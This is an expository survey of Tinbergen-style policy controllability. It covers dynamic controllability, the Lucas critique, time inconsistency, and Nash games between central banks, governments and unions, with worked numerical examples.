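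Whether the second proposition is useful depends on whose aims the policy serves. In the example, the central bank could have output 1 per cent above target and inflation on target every second year if it moved the interest rate between 1.8 above normal and 1.8 below. In the other years, output would be 1 per cent below target and inflation half a point above. Average output would be no higher than if the bank had done nothing. A government with an election every second year might like such a policy, but its citizens would gain nothing from it. The proposition is more convincing for aims that must be met by a particular date, such as the conditions for joining a currency union.

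Economists usually call a model historical if where the economy ends up depends on how it got there. The example is historical in this sense, since inflation stays at whatever level past output has left it. Tinbergen's long-run multipliers do not exist in it, because a permanently higher interest rate leads to ever-falling inflation instead of a new equilibrium, but Kalman's condition still works. Michl's *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* describes a growth model in which the long-run unemployment rate depends on the starting point. If the central bank in that model responds to both inflation and employment, the economy will generally settle in a steady state that misses both targets, which Michl attributes to the lack of a second instrument.

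### Keeping targets on a path

Governments usually want low inflation and high employment every year, not just on a given date, and this is the aim of path controllability. In the example, the central bank can make inflation follow any path it chooses from year 2 onwards, if inflation is its only target. Each year's interest rate determines output the next year and, through it, inflation the year after that. The bank cannot change inflation in year 1, which depends on output in year 0 and is therefore already fixed. Nor can it choose a path for output as well, because output has to be twice the change in inflation that follows it.

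To state the general condition, let *H* be a matrix that picks the targets out of the state. The instruments affect the targets by *HB* after one period, *HAB* after two, and so on. If *HB* already has a rank equal to the number of targets, the policymaker can put them on any path from the next period. *HB* is then simply Tinbergen's multiplier matrix for one period. If some effects take longer, the test uses the matrix

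*M*(λ) = *H*(λ*I* − *A*)⁻¹*B*

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number. *M*(λ) gives the multipliers for instruments that grow by a factor λ every period, and at λ = 1 these are the ordinary long-run multipliers. The policymaker can put the targets on any path from some later date exactly when *M*(λ) has a rank equal to the number of targets for at least one value of λ, in which case it has that rank for all but a few values. Since *M*(λ) has one column for each instrument, there must be at least as many instruments as targets.

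Suppose the government in the example also gains control of wages, and each unit of wage restraint lowers next year's inflation by 1 point. *HB* then has rank 2, and the government can hold output at 1 and inflation on target forever by keeping the interest rate 0.2 below normal and wage restraint at 0.5. Public spending would not help as a second instrument because, like the interest rate, it affects inflation only through output. This would be true even if spending took a year longer to work than the interest rate, since the two columns of *M*(λ) would still be proportional at every λ. A difference in timing alone therefore does not make two instruments independent.

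Economists and engineers worked out versions of the condition for different kinds of system. *Target path controllability of linear time-varying dynamical systems* (Wohltmann, 1985) covers economies whose structure changes over time. Its conditions are easy to check but "very strong", and they too require at least as many instruments as targets. In *Proof of a conjecture of Wohltmann on target path controllability*, Grasse (1986) proved that a condition Wohltmann had shown to be sufficient is also necessary. *On dynamic decoupling and dynamic path controllability in economic systems* (1989) connects path controllability with the assignment of instruments to targets. A government can put its targets on any path from some future time if and only if a suitable feedback rule could make each instrument affect only one target. Under such a rule, Mundell's two authorities would no longer disturb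 each other.

The mathematics does not limit how far the instruments move. Suppose a devaluation has the delayed effect that Korkman described, and each point lowers employment by 1 unit in the next year and raises it by 2 in the year after. A government that insists on 1 extra unit of employment from the first year has to raise its currency 1 point above its original value, then 3 points above it the next year, then 7, then 15. If it accepts a loss of 1 unit in the first year, it can meet the target from the second year on by devaluing by 1 point and leaving the exchange rate there.

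Buiter and Gersovitz are right that the dynamic conditions are weaker than Tinbergen's, even for path controllability. If the long-run multiplier matrix has full rank, then *M*(λ) has full rank at λ = 1, which is enough for path controllability. The reverse does not hold, because instruments can be collinear in the long run but independent over shorter periods. However, this weaker condition does not reduce the number of instruments a government needs to keep its targets on a path.

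### Why macroeconomists used so little of this

Many papers followed Preston's, but the results play a small part in how economists discuss policy. Johansen and Juselius observe that most work on policy rules does not examine how trends in the data affect whether the available instruments can control the goal variables. They focus on variables that, like inflation in the example, drift and do not return to a fixed level by themselves.

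In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020), Chatelain and Ralf trace the neglect to a dispute over whether governments should try to stabilise the economy at all. In 1948 Milton Friedman had proposed fiscal rules that do not respond to booms and slumps. Control theory is mainly about responding to deviations, so it supported those who favoured stabilisation. Economists adopted it quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s Robert Lucas, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that people undermine policy by anticipating it, and most macroeconomists then stopped using control theory to design policy, although they still used it to model households and firms. Chatelain and Ralf hold that these economists took from control theory what suited their side and overstated valid results. They say the break lasted from 1975 to 1993, when John Taylor published his rule for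 setting interest rates in response to inflation and output.

They show that the assumption of no persistence, which bears directly on Kalman's condition, had an important and unnoticed role in the dispute. Under this assumption, a shock to inflation disappears within a period, and the best policy is to leave the instrument alone. They add that economists never find zero persistence in macroeconomic data.

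The timing fits their account, but motives are harder to establish. Macroeconomists also had a good reason to hesitate, since *A* and *B* may change once people understand the policy. Wohltmann and others still kept working on controllability throughout the 1980s, partly in engineering journals, where few macroeconomists would have seen it.

### Ashby's law and the single interest rate

In *Preliminary steps toward a universal economic dynamics for monetary and fiscal policy*, Bar-Yam, Langlois-Meurinne and colleagues (2018) argue that a central bank cannot regulate an economy with the interest rate alone. They divide the economy into two loops of money. In one, wages flow to workers and return to firms as consumption. In the other, profits flow to investors and return as investment. That leaves two dimensions to regulate with only one instrument, which they compare to driving with an accelerator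 and no steering wheel. They say one variable will be under control and the other will drift until it hits some natural limit. They cite Tinbergen and the law of requisite variety, published in the 1950s by the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. In their version of the law, an effective controller needs as many dimensions as the system it regulates.

Ashby's law concerns variety, the number of different situations or responses, not dimensions. If twelve possible disturbances each need a different response and the regulator has only four responses, at least three different outcomes remain. An interest rate with 20 possible settings gives a central bank 20 responses in one period but 400 sequences over two. The law therefore does not rule out using one instrument repeatedly to regulate two variables.

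Nor does their own model rule it out. With *x* for consumption, *y* for investment and *r* for the interest rate, all as deviations, it amounts to

rate of change of *x* = *bx* + *cy* + *mr*

rate of change of *y* = *ex* + *fy* + *nr*

once the interest rate enters explicitly. Kalman's condition is the same in continuous time, and it holds unless *em*² + (*f* − *b*)*mn* − *cn*² is exactly zero. Bar-Yam and colleagues themselves argue that a coefficient in a real economy would be zero only by coincidence, and the same goes for this expression. A central bank that responds to both loops can therefore bring both back to their resting point.

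Their objection may be aimed at banks that respond to inflation alone, but that is a shortage of information, not of instruments. In the example with output and inflation, a bank that ignores output and raises the rate by 0.2 points for each point of inflation still brings both back to target, in swings that shrink by about 5 per cent a year. If it raises the rate by more than 0.4 points for each point of inflation, the swings grow.

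The equations they fit to US data are more favourable to their claim. One equation explains the growth of consumption and another the growth of investment, each by a constant and the change in the interest rate, so neither loop affects the other. Any gap in either variable then persists in full. Because the two variables have the same persistence, like the two regions where 80 per cent of a gap persisted, the rank is 1. But this result follows from leaving out the links between the loops, which their general model includes and which they consider essential to growth. They also warn that the direction of causation in these fits is uncertain.

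As historical evidence, Bar-Yam and colleagues cite the US recessions of the early 1980s, 1990s and 2000s and the crisis of 2007, which all came when investment reached two-thirds of consumption. The Federal Reserve cut its rate after each one, and the rate fell by about 4 percentage points per decade over three decades. This would fit an economy where the central bank has to keep moving its instrument further to maintain the balance between the loops. But four recessions are not many, and ageing populations or slower technical progress could also explain falling interest rates. Bar-Yam and colleagues expected growth with rates above zero to be only temporary. The Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5 per cent in 2023, and the US economy grew that year and the next.

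They are right, however, that one instrument is not enough if the aim is steady growth with a chosen ratio of consumption to investment in every year. Growth and the ratio are two separate target paths, and a government needs a second instrument, such as the taxes and benefits they recommend, to keep the economy on both.

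## When people anticipate the policy

In every example so far, the multipliers stayed the same however the government used its instruments. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that real multipliers change with policy. An estimated equation for household spending or business investment describes how people behaved while they expected one kind of policy. When people notice that the government has switched to another kind, they revise their expectations and act differently, so the equation no longer holds. Lucas aimed this objection, now known as the Lucas critique, at the framework he called "the theory of economic policy", after Tinbergen's book. He claimed little originality for it. Frisch had raised a similar issue with his question about autonomy, and Lucas thought that Tinbergen had anticipated much of the problem in 1956.

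### Multipliers that depend on the policy

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds firms part of the cost of new equipment. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated its effect on investment, implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit against recessions wants firms to know that it is temporary, so they buy now instead of later.

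If the credit is permanent, firms gain little by hurrying, because equipment will be just as cheap next year. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, each dollar of credit lowers the cost of owning the equipment for a year by 29 cents. Suppose instead that the credit is usually off for five years and then on for one. A firm that buys while it is on saves the whole dollar plus interest, or 1.14 dollars. Firms also stop holding back in the hope of a credit next year, which is worth another 17 cents. The total of 1.31 dollars is about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. Lucas expected the real ratio to be somewhat smaller, because firms need more than a year to adjust. Even so, a finance minister who assumed that a temporary credit had the same effect as a permanent one would make it several times too large.

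When people anticipate policy, both *C* and *b* in Tinbergen's equation, *y* = *Cx* + *b*, depend on the policy rule they believe the government is following. Good forecasts do not show that this dependence can be ignored. Lucas observed that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors. This works well for the next few quarters if policy changes little, but it gives no information about the effects of an untried policy.

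### When the multiplier falls to zero

The extreme case is an economy in which only surprises affect output:

*y* = *p* − *p*ᵉ

Here *y* is the deviation of output from its normal level, *p* is inflation and *p*ᵉ is the inflation people expected. In Lucas's explanation, a seller who sees the price of his own product rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising. He produces more in case his product has become more valuable. If he knew that all prices were rising at the same rate, he would have no reason to produce more.

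Suppose inflation has varied randomly around 2 per cent for many years. An economist who compares inflation with output, measured relative to its normal level, finds that output equals inflation minus 2, so an extra point of inflation seems to raise output by 1. A government that wants output to be 2 above normal therefore aims for inflation of 4 per cent. It succeeds in the first year. Once people expect 4 per cent, output equals inflation minus 4, so output returns to normal while inflation remains at 4 per cent.

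In a 1975 article, Sargent and Wallace showed that a cleverer rule would do no better. The central bank may set inflation by any formula based on information the public also has, subject to an unavoidable random error, but people who know the formula will expect exactly what it prescribes. Subtracting *p*ᵉ from *p* therefore leaves only the error. The rule affects neither the average level of output nor its variability, so anticipated monetary policy has a multiplier of zero on output. As the economist Bennett McCallum remarked, virtually all the attention the article received went to this result.

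Sargent and Wallace's result depends on strong assumptions. One is that people have rational expectations, meaning that their expectations equal the best forecast the available information allows. Such people still make mistakes, but not the same mistake every year. If people form expectations in some simpler way, even a fully understood rule will affect output. *Macroeconomic Analysis Without the Rational Expectations Hypothesis* (Woodford 2013) reviews a variety of these alternatives. A fully understood rule will also affect output if the central bank has information that the public lacks, or if unions sign wage contracts for two years, because the bank can then respond to news that arrives after they have signed.

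### Plans that are best to announce but not to carry out

Anticipation causes trouble even for a policymaker that knows the model exactly and wants what its citizens want. Take the same economy, and suppose that taxes and monopolies keep normal output too low, so that everyone would like it to be 2 higher and inflation to be zero. The loss is

*L* = *p*² + (*y* − 2)²

and the policymaker's only instrument is inflation itself, which for simplicity it can set exactly. If it can bind itself in advance, people will expect whatever it has promised, and output will be normal at any rate of inflation. The best promise is zero inflation, with a loss of 4.

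Once people believe the promise and have signed their contracts, the policymaker would do better to break it. For any given *p*ᵉ, the loss is lowest at *p* = 1 + *p*ᵉ/2:

| Expected inflation | Inflation the policymaker chooses | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

People who understand this do not believe the promise of zero inflation. They do not expect 1 either, because the policymaker would then choose 1.5. Only an expectation of 2 turns out to be right. Output then stays at its normal level, and the loss is 8, twice the loss under a binding promise. If the policymaker returned to the original plan of zero inflation while people expected 2, output would fall to 2 below normal and the loss would rise to 16.

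A plan like this, which is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, is time-inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the problem famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They called a policy consistent if each decision is the best one given past decisions and similarly chosen future ones, and showed that a consistent policy can be worse for everyone than a fixed rule. The policymaker takes the whole future into account, but has no way to make its later self consider how the later decision affects expectations now. Kydland and Prescott thought that governments were likely to end up in this position by following ordinary good practice. The table can also be read as a history in which people expect last year's inflation and the policymaker re-solves the problem every year by Theil's method.

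Kydland and Prescott gave a more everyday example. A government does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams and levees to protect them. People know that the government will build these once the houses are there, so they build the houses anyway.

A policymaker may keep its promise to protect its reputation. Acocella and colleagues describe a 1983 model by Robert Barro and David Gordon in which a central bank keeps its promise because people would otherwise stop trusting it. In the example, breaking the promise of zero inflation reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2. If people then expect inflation of 2 for one year, next year's loss is 8 instead of 4. The policymaker should therefore keep its promise unless it cares less than half as much about next year's loss as about this year's, which might be true shortly before an election.

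### A second instrument

The policymaker in the example has two targets and one instrument. Suppose it gains a second, such as an employment subsidy *s* that raises output directly:

*y* = *p* − *p*ᵉ + *s*

The policymaker can now set inflation at zero and the subsidy at 2, which reduces the loss to zero. Since no policy has a lower loss, the policymaker has no reason to deviate. If people mistakenly expected inflation of 1, the policymaker would raise the subsidy to 3, keep inflation at zero and still hit both targets. The promise of zero inflation is therefore credible without a binding rule or a reputation.

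The reason is in Kydland and Prescott's own algebra, which gives two cases where the consistent policy is also the best one. In the first, future policy does not affect what people do now. In the second, small changes in what people do now make no difference to the social objective. A policymaker that can hit all its targets is in the second case, because it can cancel the effect of any expectation. Their conclusion that there was "no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning" under rational expectations is therefore too strong. Their flood plain example has a similar remedy. They mention that a law against building there would prevent the houses, and it would give the government one instrument for construction and another for flood damage.

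Yuan and Miller (2013), in *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, stated the general rule that time inconsistency does not arise when there are as many instruments as targets. They argued that economists had wrongly blamed time inconsistency for the constant part of excessive inflation, the 2 per cent in the example, which they attributed to a lack of instruments. Even if it can commit itself, a central bank with one instrument can reach two target values in the long run only if they satisfy the economy's long-run relation between inflation and output. In the example, that relation fixes output at zero, so the bank cannot reach an output target of 2. Yuan and Miller recommend giving it a reachable output target. With a target of zero, it would choose *p* = *p*ᵉ/2, and the only correct expectation would be zero inflation. Society's loss would be 4, as under a binding promise.

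The remedy works, but the shortage of instruments explains only half the loss. With one instrument, the loss is 8 without commitment and 4 with it. The shortage accounts for the 4 that remains under commitment, and the inability to commit accounts for the other 4, including all the inflation. In the version of Yuan and Miller's own model where inflation does not depend on its past values, a central bank that can commit also keeps average inflation exactly on target with its single instrument. Excessive inflation requires both the shortage and the inability to commit, so a government can cure it by removing either.

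The second instrument must also do little harm itself. Suppose the taxes that fund the subsidy do harm, which adds 0.25*s*² to the loss. A policymaker that cannot commit to zero inflation now chooses a subsidy of 1.6, and inflation is 0.4. Its loss is 0.96, compared with 0.80 if it could commit. The subsidy is now partly a target itself, so two instruments are again too few, but the temptation to inflate is much smaller than before.

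### The count under rational expectations

Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008), in *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations*, asked whether forward-looking behaviour changes the number of instruments a government needs. Their model adds one term to the dynamic economy of the previous section:

*y*(*t*) = *Ay*(*t*−1) + *By*ᵉ(*t*+1) + *Cx*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

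Here *y* is the list of targets, *x* the list of instruments and *v* the outside influences. *B* contains the effects of what people expect for the next period. According to their theorem, a single policymaker can put the targets at any chosen values in every period, at least in expectation, if the rank of *C* equals the number of targets. The same condition applies in an economy without such expectations.

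If people know the policymaker is going to hit its targets, they expect the target values. The policymaker can then treat their expectation as a known number, like the harvest or the price of oil. It still has to solve for *x*, as in Tinbergen's problem, and whether it can do so depends only on *C*. Take one target and one instrument, with *y*(*t*) = 0.5*y*ᵉ(*t*+1) + *x*(*t*). To hold the target at 2 forever, the policymaker sets the instrument at 1, because the expectation of 2 next year contributes the other 1. If it wants 2 this year and zero afterwards, it has to set the instrument at 2 this year.

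Their proof wrongly claims that the economy always has exactly one path for any settings of the instruments. With one target over two periods, this fails if *A* times *B* equals 1, because either no path or infinitely many then fit the same settings. They also take as given what people expect after the last period. The theorem guarantees that some settings are compatible with the targets, but people might settle on other expectations that fit the same settings. Sargent and Wallace found a problem of this type in their model, where the price level is undetermined when the central bank follows an interest-rate rule.

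A policymaker with enough instruments can prevent this by adjusting them to whatever people expect, as with the subsidy of 3. One with fewer instruments must influence expectations. In many standard models, it does so by following a rule that would make inflation explode if people expected the wrong rate. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets*, object that nobody would believe such a threat, and that the policy would go badly wrong if the central bank's numbers for the model were even slightly off. They prefer to model a central bank that chooses the best policy and can commit itself at least to some extent.

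### What announcements can do

In a forward-looking economy, a policy can work before anyone carries it out. In the example with one target, announcing that the instrument will be 1 higher next year raises the target by 0.5 this year. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues call such effects anticipatory and suggest that announcements make it easier to steer an economy over time. Acocella and colleagues go further, claiming that a patient policymaker that makes credible announcements can control more targets than it has instruments, unless the anticipatory effects cancel the later ones. The main question would then shift from how to commit to a policy to how to announce it.

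A central bank that controls only the interest rate *r* can gain a second instrument by announcing future rates. Let output be *y* = −*r*, and let inflation be next year's expected inflation plus half of *y*. A jump in costs adds 2 points to inflation this year only. Raising the rate by a point now lowers this year's output by 1 and inflation by 0.5. Announcing a one-point rise for next year lowers expected inflation, and so this year's inflation, by 0.5 without changing this year's output. Because the effects of the two actions are linearly independent, the bank can reach any combination of output and inflation this year. If it leaves the rate alone now and promises a rise of 4 points next year, it meets both of this year's targets.

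The bill arrives next year, when output would be 4 below normal and inflation 2 below target. With equal weights on squared misses, a milder promise is better:

| Policy | This year: output, inflation | Next year: output, inflation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | −0.80, 1.60 | 0, 0 | 3.20 |
| Best announcement, kept | −0.69, 1.38 | −0.55, −0.28 | 2.76 |
| Same announcement, believed but broken | −0.69, 1.38 | 0, 0 | 2.38 |
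| Both targets hit this year, promise kept | 0, 0 | −4, −2 | 20 |

The best announcement would help, but the bank would rather not carry it out, because next year the jump in costs will be over and a rate rise will only do damage. People who foresee this ignore the announcement, which leaves the bank with the outcome in the first row. If the bank could also lower inflation directly by restraining wages, it could offset the jump in costs this year and would not need to promise anything.

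Acocella and colleagues are therefore right that announcements can replace missing instruments, but only if the announcements are credible, and a shortage of instruments makes them hard to believe. Their claim is more convincing when the announced measure will still serve a future target at the time it is due. In their example, a government preparing to enter a currency union can announce spending cuts for the year before the deadline. People have good reason to believe the announcement because the government will still need the cuts then.

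### Coefficients that do not stay fixed

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues conclude that the Lucas critique does not apply in a range of circumstances. Their theorem answers part of the critique, because a model with an explicit term for expectations can account for a new policy that changes only what people expect. But they assume that *A*, *B* and *C* are constant, and Lucas objected that such coefficients can depend on the policy.

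In his own model of sellers, for example, how strongly output responds to a surprise depends on how often a rise in one seller's price turns out to be a general rise. If the two sources of price changes are equally variable, sellers attribute half of any unexpected rise to their own product. If the central bank triples the variance of general surprises, they attribute only a quarter to it, and each surprise has half its former effect. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues treat the effect of output on inflation as constant in the New Keynesian model they use as an illustration, but that effect depends on how often firms change their prices, which they do more often when inflation is high.

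Such changes to the entries of *C* can also reduce its rank. Suppose the surprise economy also has a sales tax, and each point of tax adds a point to consumer prices without changing what sellers receive. The targets are the rise in consumer prices and output. In data from years of unpredictable monetary policy, the monetary policy column is (1, 1) and the tax column is (1, 0). The rank is 2, and the government seems able to hit both targets. Once it uses monetary policy systematically, people anticipate it and the monetary policy column becomes (1, 0), the same as the tax column. The rank is now 1, and the government cannot control output.

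The counting rule is more robust than the multipliers. If a government keeps *m* instruments at constant settings that everybody knows, and outcomes change smoothly with those settings, it can reach at most an *m*-dimensional set of outcomes, even if every multiplier changes. So it still needs at least as many instruments as targets. Whether that many is enough depends on *C* under the new policy, and the theorem does not show how to find *C*.

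Lucas thought economists could still learn how people behave when they understand a policy, provided the government follows a stable rule and explains it. This is why he wrote that policymakers must take citizens "into their confidence". But economists can learn this only about rules that somebody has tried. The American tax credit of 1962 was so new that Lucas thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out afterwards what firms had expected of it.

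## When several parties hold instruments and want different outcomes

The sellers and investors in Lucas's examples respond to policy, but each is too small to aim at a particular level of output or inflation. Some decision-makers are large enough to do so. A central bank, a federation of trade unions, a foreign government or a set of AI systems may hold an instrument that moves employment or prices and want a different outcome than the finance ministry does. Theil listed this conflict among the difficulties in Tinbergen's theory, and Acocella and colleagues worked out what the counting rule implies when it arises.

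A single policymaker solves the problem by finding instrument settings that hit the targets. When several parties hold instruments, a setting that suits one may give another a reason to change its own. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of settings at which no party can reduce its own loss by changing its instruments while the others keep theirs fixed.

### Two parties and one target

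The smallest example has one target and two instruments:

*y* = *h* + *a*

Party H sets *h* and party A sets *a*. If neither acts, *y* is zero. H wants *y* to be 2 but finds its instrument costly to move. A wants *y* to be 5 and can move its instrument for free. Their losses are

H: (*y* − 2)² + *h*²

A: (*y* − 5)²

Whatever H does, A can set *a* = 5 − *h*, which puts *y* at 5. H's loss is lowest when *h* = 2 − *y*. Both conditions hold only when *h* = −3 and *a* = 8, so *y* is 5.

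Suppose H now wants *y* to be 0. It pushes harder, setting *h* = −5, but A responds with *a* = 10, and *y* is still 5.

H would do better to leave its instrument alone, since with its original aim of 2 its loss would be 9 instead of 18, and *y* would be 5 in either case. But H has no reason to stop on its own, because if A kept *a* at 8 while H withdrew, *y* would rise to 8. If H had to move first and knew that A would respond, it would set *h* at zero, and A would still get its 5. *Non-neutrality of economic policy* (Acocella and Di Bartolomeo, 2005) extends the analysis to games like this, in which one party moves first.

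Di Bartolomeo and colleagues call a party's policy neutral if changes in its loss function never affect the equilibrium values of the targets. This differs from the neutrality in Sargent and Wallace's model, where anticipated monetary policy has a multiplier of zero on output. H's instrument has a multiplier of 1, the same as A's, but H has no influence because A offsets everything H does.

### The two theorems

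For longer lists of targets and instruments, let *y* be A's targets and write

*y* = *Fh* + *Ga* + *b*

where *F* and *G* are the multiplier matrices of the two parties. Suppose the rank of *G* equals the number of A's targets. If *G* is square, A can then answer any *h* with

*a* = *G*⁻¹(*y*\* − *Fh* − *b*)

which puts its targets at its desired values, *y*\*, and reduces its loss to zero. No combination that leaves A's targets anywhere else can be an equilibrium, since A would still have a reason to move. In any equilibrium, therefore, *y* = *y*\*. H's aims do not appear in this equation. This is the neutrality theorem: if one party alone has as many independent instruments as targets, the policies of all the others are neutral on the targets they share with it.

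The non-existence theorem follows from applying the same argument to H. If H also has as many independent instruments as targets, its targets must equal its desired values in equilibrium. A shared target cannot have two values at once, so no equilibrium exists if the parties want different values for it.

In the example, this happens if H's instrument becomes free as well. Suppose the parties take turns. H sets *h* at 2, which gives it the outcome it wants. A then sets *a* at 3 to bring *y* up to 5, H moves *h* to −1 to bring *y* back to 2, and A moves *a* to 6. The target goes back and forth between 2 and 5, while the instruments move another 3 units in opposite directions every round.

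If each party moves only once, in a fixed order, there is still an outcome, because the last party to move gets the result it wants. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo remark that the same inconsistency can arise when one party leads, but their remark does not apply to this case.

The neutrality theorem applies only if an equilibrium exists, and a party that controls its targets can prevent one even when the others are too weak to control theirs. *The existence of Nash equilibria in n-player LQ-games* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) shows why by counting the instruments and targets of all parties together. In equilibrium, a small move of an instrument must not help its owner, which gives one equation for each instrument. The unknowns are the values of the targets. If the parties together have more independent instruments than independent targets, the equations outnumber the unknowns,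 and an equilibrium can exist only by coincidence. Surplus instruments are therefore harmful when separate parties hold them, although they gave the single government with an import duty a welcome choice.

In the original example, H dislikes moving *h*, which makes *h* a target too, so there are two targets for two instruments. Without that dislike, there is one target and no equilibrium. A neutral party therefore needs some concern of its own that limits how far it moves its instrument.

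This is a problem for *Existence and Policy Effectiveness in Feedback Nash LQ-Games* (Acocella and Di Bartolomeo, 2007), which proves both theorems for parties that respond to each other period after period. The paper assumes that every party cares about every target and that no party is penalized for using its instruments. Under those assumptions, if one party controls all the targets, any other party with an instrument can almost always move the economy a little closer to what it wants. So although the neutrality theorem is correct, the equilibrium it describes almost never exists in the paper's model.

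Control can also be partial. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo consider a government with five targets and four instruments, where two instruments affect only the first two targets and the other two affect only the remaining three. The government hits the first two targets exactly and compromises on the rest. Other parties' policies then have no effect on the first two targets but can still affect the other three.

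### How influence fades

Suppose A's instrument also costs something to move, so that its loss is (*y* − 5)² + 0.1*a*². Its best setting is now *a* = 10(5 − *y*). Together with H's condition, *h* = 2 − *y*, this gives

*y* = 2 − *y* + 50 − 10*y*

so *y* = 52/12, or 4.33. Each unit of change in H's aim now moves *y* by 1/12. If A did not exist, H would set *h* at 1, and each unit of change in its aim would move *y* by 1/2.

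The outcome is a weighted average of three values: H's aim, A's aim, and zero, where *y* would be if nobody acted. Zero has a weight of 1, and each aim has a weight of one divided by the cost of that party's instrument. Here the weights are 1 for H's aim and 10 for A's. As A's instrument becomes cheaper, its aim crowds out the other two values:

| Cost of A's instrument | *y* if H wants 2 | *y* if H wants 0 | Change in *y* per unit of H's aim |
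|---|---|---|---|
| A does not act | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 4.33 | 4.17 | 1/12 |
| 0.01 | 4.92 | 4.90 | 1/102 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only the last row, where the cost is zero, meets the conditions of the neutrality theorem. At any positive cost, A has two targets, *y* and *a*, but only one instrument. H's influence shrinks gradually to nothing as the cost falls to zero, and at a cost of 0.01 H has hardly any left. A party can therefore become nearly powerless well before the theorem's conditions are met.

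The non-existence theorem also describes a limiting case. If both instruments have the same positive cost, an equilibrium always exists, and as that cost approaches zero, *y* approaches 3.5, halfway between the two aims. The parties also push harder against each other as the cost falls. At a cost of 1, they set *h* at −0.33 and *a* at 2.67. At a cost of 0.01, they set them at −148 and 152, which gives a *y* of 3.48. H's loss rises from 0.2 to 222 and A's from 14 to 233, even though the cost is a hundred times lower.

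Acocella and colleagues warn economists to include instrument costs only where a party really incurs them, because these costs change the properties of the game. In the example, adding a small cost for mathematical convenience creates an equilibrium where there was none, but the parties are still in an enormously wasteful conflict.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that policymakers who cannot find an equilibrium may start to choose their settings at random. This would not produce an equilibrium for H and A if both instruments were free, because a party with a squared loss does best by offsetting the other's average setting. The average settings would then have to satisfy the same contradictory equations.

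### Central banks, governments and unions

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues used the theorems to find out who prevails in a model of monetary and fiscal policy. The central bank sets the interest rate and the government sets a fiscal instrument. Output and inflation are the possible targets, and the two authorities want different values of each. Neither authority incurs a loss from moving its instrument. Six of the nine cases are below; the other three swap the two authorities' roles.

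| Central bank cares about | Government cares about | Output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | Both influence it | Both influence it |
| Inflation | Both | Both influence it | Central bank's value |
| Both | Output | Government's value | Both influence it |
| Inflation | Output | Government's value | Central bank's value |
| Inflation | Inflation | No equilibrium | No equilibrium |
| Output | Output | No equilibrium | No equilibrium |

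A central bank with one instrument gets exactly the inflation rate it wants if it cares only about inflation, but has to compromise if it also cares about output. Economists often recommend a bank that cares only about inflation because it resists the temptation to inflate, but in this model it also makes the government's views on inflation irrelevant. The fourth row is the textbook division of labour, and Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think the designers of the euro area had it in mind.

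Their historical examples for the last two rows are less convincing. They put Germany in the 1920s and the United States in the 1970s in the fifth row, as countries where both authorities saw inflation as the overriding problem. But they give no evidence that the two authorities wanted different rates of inflation, and if both wanted the same rate, an equilibrium would exist. Both countries also still had an outcome, since a missing equilibrium means only that no combination of policies would leave both authorities content to stop changing policy.

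The neutrality theorem also accounts for some older results on wages and money. Suppose a union sets the wage level *w*, the central bank sets the money supply *m*, and the price level is the average of the two, all measured as changes from last year. The change in the real wage, *w* minus prices, is then half of *w* − *m*. A union whose only goal is to raise the real wage by 1 sets *w* at *m* + 2. If the bank expands the money supply by another unit, the union raises wages by another unit, and the real wage stays the same, as does employment if it depends on the real wage.

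According to Acocella and colleagues, Gylfason and Lindbeck suggested in 1994 that monetary policy regains its effect when unions also want stable prices. Such a union has two targets and one instrument. If it gives equal weight to the squared change in prices, its best choice is *w* = 1, whatever the bank does. Each extra unit of money then lowers the real wage by half a unit.

Later studies found that when firms and unions have market power, monetary policy can affect output even if unions have no explicit concern about inflation. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo proposed in 2004 that these unions implicitly share a target with the central bank. This may be right, but it makes counting targets and instruments less useful as a test, because an economist who can add implicit targets after seeing the result can reconcile the theorem with almost any model.

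### When the parties agree

If H and A both want *y* to be 5 and using the instruments carries no penalty, every pair of settings that adds up to 5 is an equilibrium, including 5 and 0, 2.5 and 2.5, and 100 and −95. The parties agree on the target but can still miss it. If each expects the other to do nothing, both set their instruments at 5 and *y* is 10. If each expects the other to choose 5, both choose 0 and *y* is 0. Acocella and colleagues describe this as a coordination failure. One party can prevent it by announcing a fixed setting and keeping to it. A small penalty on using each instrument also leaves only one equilibrium. With a penalty of 0.01 on each, both parties set their instruments at 2.49.

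Parties that agree can also control together what none of them controls alone. Take the model economy of demand and the external balance with *k* = 0.5, and suppose the finance ministry and the central bank both want demand to rise by 2 and the balance to improve by 1. Each has one instrument for two targets. If each minimises the same loss without consulting the other, there is only one equilibrium, with public spending up by 5.2 and the interest rate up by 3.2 points, and both targets are met. (Unlike under Mundell's assignment, each authority here cares about both targets.)

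We can now add regional governments that want demand to stay where it is. They can cut their own spending, *s*, but dislike doing so, and their loss is *X*² + *s*². In equilibrium they cut spending by 2, the ministry raises its spending by 7.2 instead of 5.2, and demand still rises by 2. If the regions wanted demand to fall by 2, they would cut spending by 4 and the ministry would raise its spending by 9.2. The regions face an implicit coalition, a concept Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Piacquadio (2009) used to generalise the theorems in *Conflict of interests, (implicit) coalitions and Nash policy games*. Its members act as one party, without needing an agreement or common plan, if they want the same values for the targets they share and have as many instruments between them as targets.

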